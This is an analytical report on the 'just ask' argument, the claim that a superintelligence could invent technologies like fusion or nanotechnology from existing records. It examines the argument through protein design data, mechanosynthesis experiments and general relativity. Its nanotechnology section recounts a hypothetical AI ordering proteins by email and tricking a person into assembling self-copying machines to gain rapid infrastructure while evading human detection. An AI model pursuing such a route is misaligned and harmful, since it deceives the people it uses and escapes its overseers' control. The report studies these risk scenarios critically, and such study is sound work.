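# Could a superintelligent AI invent from what humans already know? The "just ask" argument, tested case by case

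## What the argument says and what it assumes

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far outperforms the best humans at almost every cognitive task. People have long disagreed about how much such a system could do by thinking alone. In a thought experiment that isolates this question, someone asks a superintelligence for an invention that human researchers would need decades to reach, such as a practical fusion reactor. The system returns a complete design using only what people have already written down, without running experiments or taking measurements. The argument that a superintelligence could do this appears in many places and has no settled name, so this report calls it the "just ask" argument.

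Scott Phoenix, founder of the AI start-up Vicarious, gave a nearly pure version of the argument in an NZ Herald article. He imagined a person with a photographic memory who has read every document ever written and thinks for 60,000 years in each passing second. He said such a mind could work out how to build a fusion reactor. Other enthusiasts include some laboratory work. In Huge Conversations' *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next* (2025), an interview by Cleo Abram, OpenAI head Sam Altman described what he would like a future model to do about a particular cancer. The model reads everything it can find, then asks for a technician to run nine experiments and wait two months for the cells to grow. After a surprise, it asks for one more experiment. The next steps are a new molecule, studies in mice, studies in people and the drug regulator. Both stories begin with a request, but most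 of the time in Altman's passes in laboratories and clinics.

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, splits forecasts of this kind into two parts. First, AIs become far better than human experts, and then those AIs build futuristic technology within a couple of years. Epoch AI finds the first part quite plausible and complains that almost nobody has worked on the second. The "just ask" argument assumes the first part, so whether it holds depends entirely on the second.

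### Three claims under one label

People who make the argument tend to slide between three claims that need different evidence.

The existing-means claim is that the AI can reach its goal with techniques humans already have, so nobody needs to invent anything. For example, a family with a cold house needs insulation, which builders have known how to fit for generations. The family lacks only the money or an available builder. Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, makes a claim of this sort about living standards. He expects general-purpose AI, which could learn and perform well any task that humans can perform well, to make the world economy roughly ten times larger simply through better and wider use of existing technology.

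The recombination claim is that published knowledge contains unnoticed combinations that would yield new inventions. Wheels and suitcases were both familiar long before most travellers had a suitcase with wheels. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, observes that much of what an outstanding scientist does is put together knowledge from the scientific literature. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the gene-editing tool CRISPR as an example in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He writes that biologists had known about the underlying bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could repurpose it for editing genes. This simplifies the history a little, because for much of that period biologists did not know that the system protected bacteria against viruses, and they confirmed it by experiment. The 25 years therefore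 include time spent discovering what the system did, as well as time when biologists had the relevant knowledge but missed the connection.

The existing-data claim is that observations already on record are enough to derive new theories or working designs without new experiments. It is the most ambitious of the three claims. For example, a householder who goes through two years of electricity bills may notice that consumption fell in the one month when the old freezer was unplugged, and conclude, without attaching a meter, that the freezer is wasting power. The clearest general statement of the claim is in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction. According to the page, a sufficiently smart reasoner can often skip a test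 because earlier observations already contain the answer.

Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others. We can know that insulation would warm the house without knowing whether the engineering journals contain the ideas for a new heating system. A successful recombination shows that readers had missed a link between two known things, but every new theory might still need new measurements. A deduction from old physics data doesn't show whether an AI with a practical goal would need any physics beyond the textbooks. Doubts about one claim don't carry over to the others either. Showing that no AI could deduce new physics from existing data would not establish that a dangerous AI would need it.

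Even within the existing-data claim, how much the data can reveal depends on the question. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) recounts an exchange about nuclear weapons. He had suggested that a superintelligence in 1800 could not have arrived at them by thought alone, because even the possibility would have seemed implausible without many experiments. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the sun was evidence enough to take very large explosions seriously, since no known process explained what kept it burning. Nielsen accepted that clever people can deduce surprising things from little evidence. But Branwen's reasoner could only suspect from the sun that some enormous source of energy exists, not identify uranium as a source or work out how to purify it.

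### What has to be true for the answer to work

A request can produce a working invention only if five assumptions hold. Someone must have recorded the knowledge the invention requires, and the record must be reliable. The system must be able to compute the answer in a reasonable time. The design must work with little testing, and a person or machine must be able to build it.

Records are incomplete for more than one reason. Some practical skill, which philosophers call tacit knowledge, passes from person to person through doing and is never fully written down. For example, a technician who keeps delicate cells alive does things that the protocol leaves out. In other cases, nobody has made the observation. Amodei points to particle physicists, who have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligence would help them drastically,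 except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Even where data exist, they may be poor. Amodei once collected large datasets on the proteins in biological samples, and he describes them as noisy and lacking basic information, such as which type of cell a protein came from, which part of the cell it was in, and what stage of its life the cell had reached. A superintelligent AI could compare thousands of papers and catch many errors that human readers miss, but it could not recover distinctions that no instrument recorded.

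The assumption about computing is easy to overlook, because an answer can follow from known laws and still be too hard to compute. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids flow, ought to follow from the Schrödinger equation, which governs how atoms and molecules behave. But Nielsen wrote in 2023 that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet derived them for water, after some twenty years of active work on water from first principles. A superintelligence might well do better there, but chaotic systems are harder. When three bodies pull on one another by gravity, a tiny error in their starting positions generally grows so fast that Amodei thinks even an incredibly powerful AI would predict their motion only marginally further ahead than present computers do.

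How much testing a design needs depends partly on how serious a failure would be. Software engineers can release a program that half works and fix it as it breaks. Engineers who build space probes can't, so they spend a long time getting the probe right before launch. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses this contrast as practical evidence that thought can substitute for trial and error. It is fair evidence, but physicists know the laws that govern a probe's motion very accurately, and its builders test the parts on the ground. A new drug enters a body that nobody can model nearly as well.

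The AI in Amodei's essay has no body, but it can build things by ordering materials, operating laboratory equipment through a computer and giving instructions to people. Building still takes time, because suppliers have to deliver the materials and machines have to run.

All five assumptions are less likely to hold together than any one is alone. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding and they were independent, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice they are linked, and the failure of one need not stop the AI, since it can arrange for someone to take a measurement it lacks. But it is then doing research, with the delays and equipment that involves, and the pure "just ask" argument no longer describes it. The existing-means claim does not depend on most of these assumptions, because people have already recorded, tested and used the techniques it relies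 on. The main remaining question is whether the AI can get them carried out at the scale it needs.

### Why the argument matters to catastrophic risk

An AI that needed ten years of laboratory work to reach a harmful goal would have to acquire equipment, get help from many people and avoid attention the whole time. Each of those needs would give someone a chance to notice and stop it. An AI that could go straight from a request to a finished invention would need little time, equipment or help, so most of those chances would disappear.

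The same holds for people who misuse an AI. In his 2025 essay, Nielsen argues that superintelligent systems could rapidly uncover dangerous technologies that would otherwise have taken centuries to find or never been found, and that they would greatly reduce the expertise and resources such work now requires. He is concerned about the power such a system gives whoever holds it, whether or not the AI has escaped human control. He thinks the strongest sceptical reply is that societies have usually coped with new technologies by dealing with problems as they appeared. He agrees that this works well in the short term. But it depends on technology changing slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and the "just ask" argument is in effect a claim that they could have very little time to do so.

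In his 2023 notes, Nielsen separates two questions that discussions of this danger often blur. The first is whether a cheap and simple means of enormous destruction exists. This is a question about physics and what people can make with present technology, and one could ask an all-knowing oracle about it without mentioning AI. The second is whether a superintelligence could find such a means if it exists. Nielsen thinks the gap between present human understanding and complete understanding is probably extremely large, so an AI could be far ahead of every human scientist and still, unlike the oracle, be very far from knowing everything. His intuition is nonetheless that both answers may be yes, though he says well-informed people's hunches on the first question differ widely.

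### Nielsen's three barriers

To estimate how much a superintelligence would speed up science, Nielsen distinguishes an intellectual, a resource and an experimental barrier.

The intellectual barrier is the difficulty of coming up with the right idea. Some problems may be too hard even for a superintelligence. Nielsen gives the example of NP-hard problems, which nobody knows a fast general method for solving. Many tasks in engineering design and mathematical proof resemble these problems, in that hardly anyone can find an answer that any competent person could check.

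Theorists predicted the Higgs boson decades before it was detected, and the barrier to detecting it was resources. The physicists' intelligence helped, since better detectors probably lowered the cost, but they still had to build an enormous accelerator.

The experimental barrier is the need to find things out by observing the world. Nielsen considers it naive to think that an AI could radically speed up all of science by "just thinking", a view that the technology writer Kevin Kelly mockingly calls "thinkism". Experienced scientists reply that being very smart does not remove the need for experiments. Nielsen builds on their point by proposing a test for when experiment is unavoidable, which is to ask how much medicine someone could work out from a perfect theory of all physics and unlimited computing power. Nielsen's answer is surprisingly little. Human bodies store hereditary information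 in DNA and build proteins with a molecular machine called the ribosome because of how life happened to begin and evolve on Earth. The perfect theory might show that such molecules are possible, but someone would have to look at a cell to learn that human cells use them rather than some other possible chemistry.

Facts like these are contingent, meaning someone has to observe them because nobody can deduce them from general laws. They dominate medicine and, according to Nielsen, climate science, psychology and astrophysics.

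The test is sound, but it shows only that someone must observe a contingent fact at some point, not that the AI must observe it again. Biologists described DNA and the ribosome long ago, for example. A defender of the existing-data claim can therefore accept Nielsen's whole argument and reply that the facts needed for a given invention are already in the journals. The dispute is then about how many of the relevant contingent facts people have recorded in each field. Nielsen suspects that a good deal is still missing for the human body, since researchers keep discovering entire systems in it that nobody knew about. In the Huge Conversations interview, Altman guessed that much of science will need new instruments and experiments, but stressed that nobody knows.

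Thinking works best when an accurate theory already includes the contingent facts. Nielsen's example is public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages over a line that anyone can tap. Its discoverers found a new phenomenon, not a refinement of an old one, by reasoning from existing ideas in computing and cryptography. Epoch AI gives a physical example. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. In his equation, a rocket's gain in speed equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass. With known figures for fuels, he could calculate that liquid hydrogen and oxygen would get a rocket to those speeds and that gunpowder would not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later, which shows how much work can remain after the central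 calculation is right. Epoch AI chose the case to show that early design work can succeed, and admits that it picked a success.

### The speed-up formula

A simple formula shows why those remaining steps matter so much. Computer scientists call it Amdahl's law. If a task spends a share p of its total time on one activity, and that activity becomes s times faster while everything else stays the same, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

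1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* illustrates the point with a shopping trip that takes three hours, two spent riding a horse to the shop and back and one spent in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel time to 0.2 hours and the whole trip to 1.2 hours. In the formula, p is two thirds and s is 10, so the trip becomes 1 / (0.333 + 0.067), or 2.5, times faster. Even instantaneous travel would make the trip only three times faster, because the hour in the shop would remain. That hour is the bottleneck, the step that limits how fast the whole process can go.

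The same formula applies to research, with thinking in place of travel. If thinking takes half the time in a project, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster roughly doubles the project's speed. If thinking takes 99 per cent of the time, the same AI makes the project about 91 times faster. The pure "just ask" argument assumes that p equals 1, so that invention requires only thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the more moderate argument that AI able to replace human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. On the formula alone, that tenfold gain requires the accelerated activities to have taken up at least 90 per cent of the original time.

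The formula's weakness is its condition that everything else stays the same. The website that the shopping trip comes from uses it to concede that experiments can hold up even very fast thinkers. It then argues that the comparison overstates the problem, because a clever planner can also shorten the hour in the shop, for instance by finding a quicker test. It cites the Human Genome Project, the effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, which planners expected to take fifteen years and $3 billion. The project took thirteen years and came in $300 million under budget, with improved methods doing most of the mapping in the last two years. Those methods did speed up the project, but only by about 15 per cent overall, because they arrived so late.

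Amodei expects the same process to go further with powerful AI. He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, the extra output from a little more of one input. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He argues that AI will at first be limited by shortages of things other than intelligence, such as data and the time that cells take to grow, but will gradually get round many of these limits. He rejects both the idea that AI will transform the world in days and the idea that superhuman intelligence will add very little. In biology, he thinks that the most important discoveries, mostly new tools for measuring or altering living things, could come ten or more times as often with many more talented researchers. He argues that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on lengthy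 trial and error. He also argues that many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so teams could pursue them in parallel.

That last reason also shows a limit of the formula, which describes how long one project takes, not how many can run at once. A million AI researchers could work on thousands of diseases at the same time. But if the third experiment on a disease depends on the result of the second, the extra researchers still have to wait for the cells.

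## Proteins ordered by mail: the nanotechnology scenario

In the best-known version of the "just ask" argument, everything that has to happen outside the AI takes about a week. In the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI that acquires molecular nanotechnology mainly by sending emails. Molecular nanotechnology means machines that build things by putting individual atoms or molecules in chosen places.

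The scenario starts with proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. In 2008 nobody could reliably predict that shape from the order of the amino acids, a challenge biologists called the protein folding problem.

Yudkowsky's AI solves the protein folding problem well enough to design proteins that will work together. It sends the designs to commercial laboratories, which make molecules to order and deliver them by courier. It then pays someone to combine them, or tricks someone into doing it. The proteins assemble themselves into a crude molecular machine that can follow the AI's instructions. The AI uses that machine to build a better one, and continues until it has machines made of material much stronger than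 protein.

Yudkowsky estimated that an AI could go from solving the folding problem to having nanotechnology in about a week. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a person would have the equivalent of about 19,000 years to think in that week. He stressed that this was only a route he had happened to think of, and that a mind with so much time might find a better one. An older essay from the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, describes an even faster scenario, in which the AI solves protein folding within hours and receives the proteins two days after ordering them.

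He chose nanotechnology because it would give the AI what he calls rapid infrastructure, a way to act on the outside world quickly and on a large scale. Very small machines work fast, and atoms are a ready supply of identical parts. If each machine could copy itself in an hour, one machine would become about a trillion in 40 hours (2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²).

Parts of this story are easier to defend than others. Companies already make DNA and proteins to order, so the deliveries rely only on the existing-means claim. Solving the folding problem from data biologists have already recorded is an example of the existing-data claim. The first molecular machine is the difficult part, because the AI has no earlier machine of the same type to learn from and leaves itself almost no time for testing.

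### Kelly's objection and a reply to it

Kevin Kelly coined the mocking word "thinkism" for stories like this one, which he thought confused intelligence with work. In *Thinkism*, Kelly (2008) quoted the Singularity Institute's version, asked what would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared, and answered "not much". The institute had supposed that even humans could probably overcome the difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think. Kelly replied that no amount of thinking would be enough.

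He wrote that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, or produce a working fusion reactor in a day by studying the records of nuclear fission experiments. Researchers don't yet have the observations needed to identify the right hypothesis, and thinking about possible data doesn't produce them.

Collecting those observations takes time. Cells grow at their own pace however fast the scientist thinks, so experiments on living things last days, months or years. Kelly expected that people would one day simulate cells on computers, but someone would still have to check the simulation against real cells, which would be just as slow. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) still treats such "virtual cells" as a goal. It suggests that the best way to build them is probably to combine AI with mathematical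 models first developed for materials like toothpaste and ketchup.

A reader of Kelly's essay objected that biologists and astrophysicists already experiment on detailed computer models of what they study, and that this is a form of thinking. The objection holds as far as the models are accurate, but making a model of a cell accurate requires measuring cells.

Kelly ended by telling his readers to relax, but his argument doesn't support that conclusion. He accepted that a superintelligent AI would speed up science and that some experiments take only days. An AI that needed fifty rounds of experiments, each lasting three days, would finish in five months. His main examples, cancer and ageing, are also harder than the task Yudkowsky's AI faces. A treatment for ageing has to work inside a human body for years, while the first molecular machine only has to work in a container whose contents the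 AI has chosen.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, divides the dispute into two questions: how much data a reasoner needs to reach a conclusion, and whether experiments can go faster than people are used to.

On data, the reply lists inventions that came long after their ingredients were available. Ancient civilisations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. People had lenses about 2,700 years ago, but nobody built a microscope until the modern era. These delays support the recombination claim, although the microscope is a weaker example because makers also had to learn to produce clear glass and grind it accurately.

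*Think Twice* also cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture six pixels by seven, about 168 bits of information. But the participants already knew what Napoleon looked like. Picking one face out of a million familiar ones takes only about 20 bits (2²⁰ ≈ 1 million). Someone who had never seen him could not have drawn him from those 42 pixels. A reasoner can therefore manage with little data when it already has a detailed list of possible answers, but it needs much more when it has to discover the possibilities.

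The reply questions Kelly's assumption that experiments run at a fixed rate. It may be impossible to speed up a cell, but researchers might get the same answer from faster chemical reactions that imitate part of it. They can also make experiments smaller, run many at once and choose the most informative ones. One robotic system in the essay tests 1,536 compounds at a time. Sometimes researchers can avoid the slow question altogether. For example, doctors might extend life by repairing the damage of ageing faster than it builds up, without understanding all its causes.

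The essay's historical evidence for such a speed-up is weaker. It credits the Second World War with radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years, and suggests that innovation may have run three or four times faster than before. But engineers had already demonstrated radar and flown a jet aircraft before the war began. Even a fourfold gain would be far too small to turn decades of research into a week.

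Both sides accept that an AI would need some physical experiments to check its models. They disagree about how many it would have to do one after another. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand, but it gives no measured example of a saving that large.

### AlphaFold and stored experiments

Protein folding is the part of the scenario that has since been tested. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, largely solved the problem of predicting the structures of single proteins. The test was a blind contest in which the organisers gave out amino-acid sequences whose structures laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median score was about 92 out of 100, which is close to the accuracy of the laboratory measurements.

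Yudkowsky was therefore right that the problem was solvable, and solving it did not take a superintelligence. He has cited the result against later critics of his scenario, saying that the same kind of reasoning would have led them in 2008 to declare protein folding out of reach. He also points out that the AI in his scenario would not need to predict the shape of every natural protein, because it designs its own and can choose ones that fold in especially predictable ways.

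However, AlphaFold 2 relied on existing data rather than working out the shapes from the laws of physics. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which laboratories have contributed since 1971. The archive's managers estimate that replacing a structure would cost about $100,000 on average, so replacing all 170,000 would cost roughly $17 billion. The program also compares each protein with its relatives in other species. If two distant parts of the chain tend to change together as the protein evolves, they probably touch when it folds. AlphaFold 2 generally does worse on proteins with few known relatives.

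The archive stores the results of experiments that other people had already done. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for every structure in the archive at the time. This is impressive evidence for the existing-data claim, and it shows that Kelly underestimated how many new facts a program could extract from old measurements. But the archive held many thousands of examples of exactly what the program had to predict, all in a consistent form. No similar archive exists for molecular machines, because nobody has built them.

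A predicted structure also doesn't fully explain what a protein does. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape a protein settles into, but a designer also needs to know how the protein moves, how fast it drives a chemical reaction and what else it sticks to. Changing a single amino acid can disable an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a reaction, while hardly altering its shape. A molecular machine depends on such details because its parts have to move and react in the right order.

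### How often designed proteins work

Protein designers work in the opposite direction from AlphaFold 2. They start with a job they want a protein to do, use a computer to find a chain of amino acids that should do it, and then have the protein made and tested. The share of designs that pass is a fairly direct measure of how far computing has replaced trial and error.

The most common job for a designed protein is to stick to a chosen target, usually another protein. In 2022 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington was testing many thousands of designs for each target, and typically fewer than 1 per cent worked. In 2023 the laboratory reported a 19 per cent success rate across five targets with a new design program, RFdiffusion. A 2025 paper on another program, BindCraft, reported rates between 10 and 100 per cent depending on the target, averaging about 46 per cent over twelve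 targets. The groups used different targets and tests, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the improvement is far too large for those differences to explain.

Antibodies are harder to design because they bind their targets with flexible loops. According to Chai Discovery's own figures, reported in 2025, about 16 per cent of the antibodies designed by its Chai-2 model stuck to their targets, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for earlier computational methods. The company said it tested no more than 20 designs for each of 52 targets and found at least one that worked for half of the targets.

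Yudkowsky's scenario requires proteins that do much more than stick to a target. Enzymes are harder to design because they must hold several chemical groups in precise positions while a reaction passes through a series of stages. Baker's laboratory reported new enzymes for a multi-stage reaction in 2025, after repeated rounds of design and testing.

A machine with many parts is harder still. Suppose it needs ten different proteins, and each design has a 46 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all ten would work at the first attempt is about 1 in 2,400 (0.46¹⁰ ≈ 0.0004). If the AI raised the chance for each part to 95 per cent, the whole set would work about 60 per cent of the time. It could also order several versions of every part, but someone would then have to do experiments to find out which versions worked.

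A superintelligence would presumably design proteins better than BindCraft does, and the progress since 2022 makes high success rates easy to imagine. But that progress drew on earlier experiments, because RFdiffusion and BindCraft both use neural networks trained on data from the Protein Data Bank.

### From protein to diamond

Proteins hold their folded shapes mainly through weak forces, so the last stage of the scenario uses stiffer materials. Yudkowsky has described the result as "diamondoid bacteria", meaning tiny self-copying machines made of a diamond-like material. The idea goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1992 book *Nanosystems* analysed molecular-scale gears, computers and factories.

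*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins its defense of the idea with biology. Algae are already microscopic factories that run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. But evolution has great difficulty producing improvements that require several changes at once if none of the changes helps alone. A designer who can plan ahead should do better. In 1998, for example, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated that an artificial red blood cell containing a tiny diamond or corundum pressure vessel could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells.

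Freitas's calculation is about what physics allows, and the page acknowledges that building his cell is a separate problem. Algae show that self-copying machines are possible, but they evolved through billions of years of trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence could build advanced nanotechnology because they think the work is mostly a problem of thought. They don't expect the testing to take very long, though they give no estimate, and they say their book's argument doesn't depend on their guess about nanotechnology.

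A computational physicist who writes online as titotal looked instead at what happened when researchers tried. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023) follows the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle began in the early 2000s. Its members were pursuing mechanosynthesis, making molecules by pushing atoms into position instead of letting them collide at random in a liquid or gas. They hoped to place atoms on diamond, assemble complex structures, run many assemblers in parallel and have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Almost everyone involved worked on theory. In its list of unsolved problems, the collaboration invites researchers to do theoretical studies and, in some cases, experiments.

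One simulated tool, designed to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, illustrates the difficulty. A tool that small cannot grip the atoms, so it has to bond chemically with them and then break the bond at the right moment. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick and then ripping it away. In the simulation, the atoms bonded to the surface easily but tended to come away again when the tool pulled back. The better of two versions failed four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, that version succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

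The only experimental team in the project, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Diamond's surface is so hard to image at atomic scale that apparently only one group had ever managed it. Without an image, the experimenters could not tell whether they had placed an atom. The theorists' calculations about the best tool had not revealed this problem. Moriarty's team moved to silicon, which is easier to work with, and made a tiny switch that a microscope tip could flip by mechanical force.

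From this history, titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the existing rate of research, if anyone could build them at all. An AI would speed up the research, but it would still have to wait for people to deliver parts, prepare samples and find out why experiments failed. Simulation would avoid only some of these delays, because good approximations to the quantum equations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. titotal also doubted that the protein machines in Yudkowsky's scenario would help much with diamond, since a floppy biological molecule would hold a tool less steadily than a computer-controlled microscope does.

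Several commenters replied that we can't infer much about a superintelligence from the slow progress of a small, underfunded human project. That objection is fair, because titotal mostly considered the next decade or so and assumed no sudden explosion in machine intelligence. But titotal later doubted that even a million superintelligences could invent nanotechnology in a year with the resources available on Earth, because they could not set up enough experiments. The other side answered that someone in 1600 could have dismissed flying machines in the same way. titotal replied that someone in 1600 who said flying machines were at least a century away would have been right.

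Other commenters thought diamond didn't matter, because an AI might achieve as much by altering living cells. They disagreed about whether a change of method should make anyone less worried. One compared the situation to a passenger who says a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, the passenger says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The ship may still sink, but on this view the other passengers should be a little less sure that it will. A critic replied that the boilers had only ever been an example. That reply is stronger if the AI has many separate routes, since losing one would then hardly matter. But Yudkowsky used nanotechnology as his concrete example for years, so doubts about it should reduce the worry somewhat.

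The experiments have advanced since titotal wrote. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Kirby (2026) reported placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on a silicon surface and joining carbon to carbon, step by step, to form chains. Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors. A month later, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) described adding carbon atoms to a silicon crystal and removing silicon atoms from it. Both papers are preprints from CBN Nano Technologies, the Canadian company developing the technique.

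Placing a single pair of carbon atoms had been too hard for the earlier project, so this is real progress. Human researchers made it about two decades after that project began, using silicon, which titotal had suggested might be more useful for experiments than diamond. The structures are small and cannot copy themselves or build anything, and parallel assembly and the nanofactory are still to come. A superintelligence might have chosen silicon and the right tools much sooner, but it would still have needed a clean silicon crystal and a microscope that can detect single atoms to find out whether the carbon had stayed in place.

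## General relativity: how much can be deduced from data already collected

Molecular machines are an unfavourable case for the claim that existing data is enough, because nobody had data on how carbon atoms behave at the tip of a probe until someone tried it. General relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in November 1915, is probably the most favourable case in the history of science. By then, the observation that best supported it had been in print for more than fifty years.

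### Mercury and the eclipse

Mercury orbits the Sun in an ellipse that slowly turns. The pull of the other planets explains most of the turning, but in 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier showed that Newton's law of gravity left a small part unexplained. He put it at 38 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), and Simon Newcomb later revised this to about 43.

In Einstein's theory, the ellipse turns during each orbit by an extra angle of

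6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a half the length of the ellipse and e a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, and 415 × 0.1035 is 43. Astronomers and physicists already knew every quantity in the formula, so Einstein had nothing to adjust to make the answer fit.

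The theory also predicted, before anyone had checked, that starlight just grazing the Sun should bend by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the 0.87 that follows from treating light as particles falling under Newton's law. British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during the eclipse of May 1919. Their best plates from Sobral in Brazil gave 1.98 arcseconds, with a stated error of 0.12, and those from the island of Príncipe gave 1.61, with an error of 0.30. A second telescope at Sobral gave roughly 0.9, but its images were out of focus and the astronomers discounted them.

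Yudkowsky and Soares argue that waiting for the eclipse did not delay any real progress, because Mercury's orbit had already shown that Einstein was right. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they say the rule that only new observations count is a crutch. Scientists need it because people who already know the answer can fool themselves, or cheat, when they fit a theory to it. A reasoner without those faults could give old data as much weight as new data.

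A rough calculation supports them. Suppose two theories' predictions differ by Δ, and a measurement has a typical random error of σ. On average, the measurement favours the better theory by about Δ²/(2σ² ln 2) bits, where each bit doubles the odds. If the error on Mercury's drift was two arcseconds, the 43-arcsecond discrepancy gave over 300 bits of evidence against Newton's law. The Príncipe plates gave about 6 bits and the good Sobral plates about 39.

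But those 300 bits are evidence only against Newton's law with nothing added. Le Verrier had explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune where he said it would be. He explained Mercury's drift in the same way, and astronomers spent decades looking for a planet that doesn't exist. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. That also gives 43 arcseconds, and astronomers needed precise work on the Moon's orbit to rule it out. Einstein's explanation was better because it had no adjustable number, but the data could support it only after someone had thought of it.

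Yudkowsky and Soares put the wait for the eclipse at eight years, counting from 1911, when Einstein first published a figure for the bending of starlight. The eclipse came only three and a half years after he finished the theory. His 1911 figure was 0.83 arcseconds, close to the Newtonian value, because he had not yet realised that space is curved as well as time. Anyone who relied on his reasoning then would have been wrong by a factor of two.

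The two authors add that a civilisation with space flight could have tested the theory in less than a day by putting a clock on a satellite. They are right, but satellites and atomic clocks did not exist until about forty years after the theory. In their more useful example, the engineers who built the first GPS satellites made them able to keep time with or without Einstein's correction. A builder who is unsure which of two theories is right can sometimes prepare for both instead of testing them.

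### A falling apple on a webcam

Einstein drew on centuries of astronomy, and Yudkowsky thinks a better reasoner could have managed with far less. In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, the stars begin to flicker, one star each second. The people of this imaginary Earth have an average IQ of 140, and many are as capable as Einstein. After a month and a half they have recorded 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid. Another grid arrives every ten years. To avoid fooling themselves, they show gifted students only the first 32 rows of a grid and see whether the students' theories predict the remaining 224. The second grid helps them choose between their two leading theories, the third forces a major revision, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

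The senders turn out to be slow-witted aliens who are running our universe as a simulation. The humans get onto the aliens' computer network and carry out the mail-order nanotechnology scenario, with themselves in the role of the AI. This takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens. Even in the story, though, the humans read the aliens' physics papers, so they benefit from someone else's experiments.

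Yudkowsky then claims that in the real world, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory. He adds that it might guess the theory from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

Yudkowsky supports this with Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of reasoning that considers every explanation a computer program could express. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then drops the programs that contradict the data. One bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining weight. A few video frames contain millions of bits, so the theoretical limit on what they could reveal is far above what humans achieve. No computer can carry out the full procedure, and Yudkowsky says he would bet that even a superintelligence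 could not come close to using its data efficiently.

A commenter on LessWrong, the discussion forum Yudkowsky founded, similarly thought that a few minutes of video would be enough to derive Newton's physics, and probably relativity and quantum physics too, especially if the video included the night sky. The commenter argued that general relativity takes only a few thousand bits to write as a program, and that few other programs that short would fit the video. The commenter also said that any picture of the night sky shows gravity bending light, but in an ordinary picture the bending is too small for a viewer to measure. The Sun bends light arriving at a right angle to its direction by about 0.004 arcseconds, while one pixel of a typical wide-angle photograph covers more than 50 arcseconds.

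### What the pixels leave out

titotal, the physicist who examined the history of diamond nanotechnology, answered the webcam claim in 2023. The reply accepts that the first frames would teach a superintelligence a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the way its markings shift suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame makes it possible to see acceleration. But the gains soon shrink, because the hundredth frame mostly repeats what the first twenty contained. A camera with 400 megapixels records very little if the lens cap is on.

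Newton's law says that all masses attract one another, so titotal asks whether a video could show this attraction between two apples. If each weighs 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, with no other forces acting, each would move 1.3 nanometres towards the other, roughly the width of ten atoms. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an error in dividing force by mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. A video of two falling apples would therefore show them accelerating downwards, but no sign of them attracting each other.

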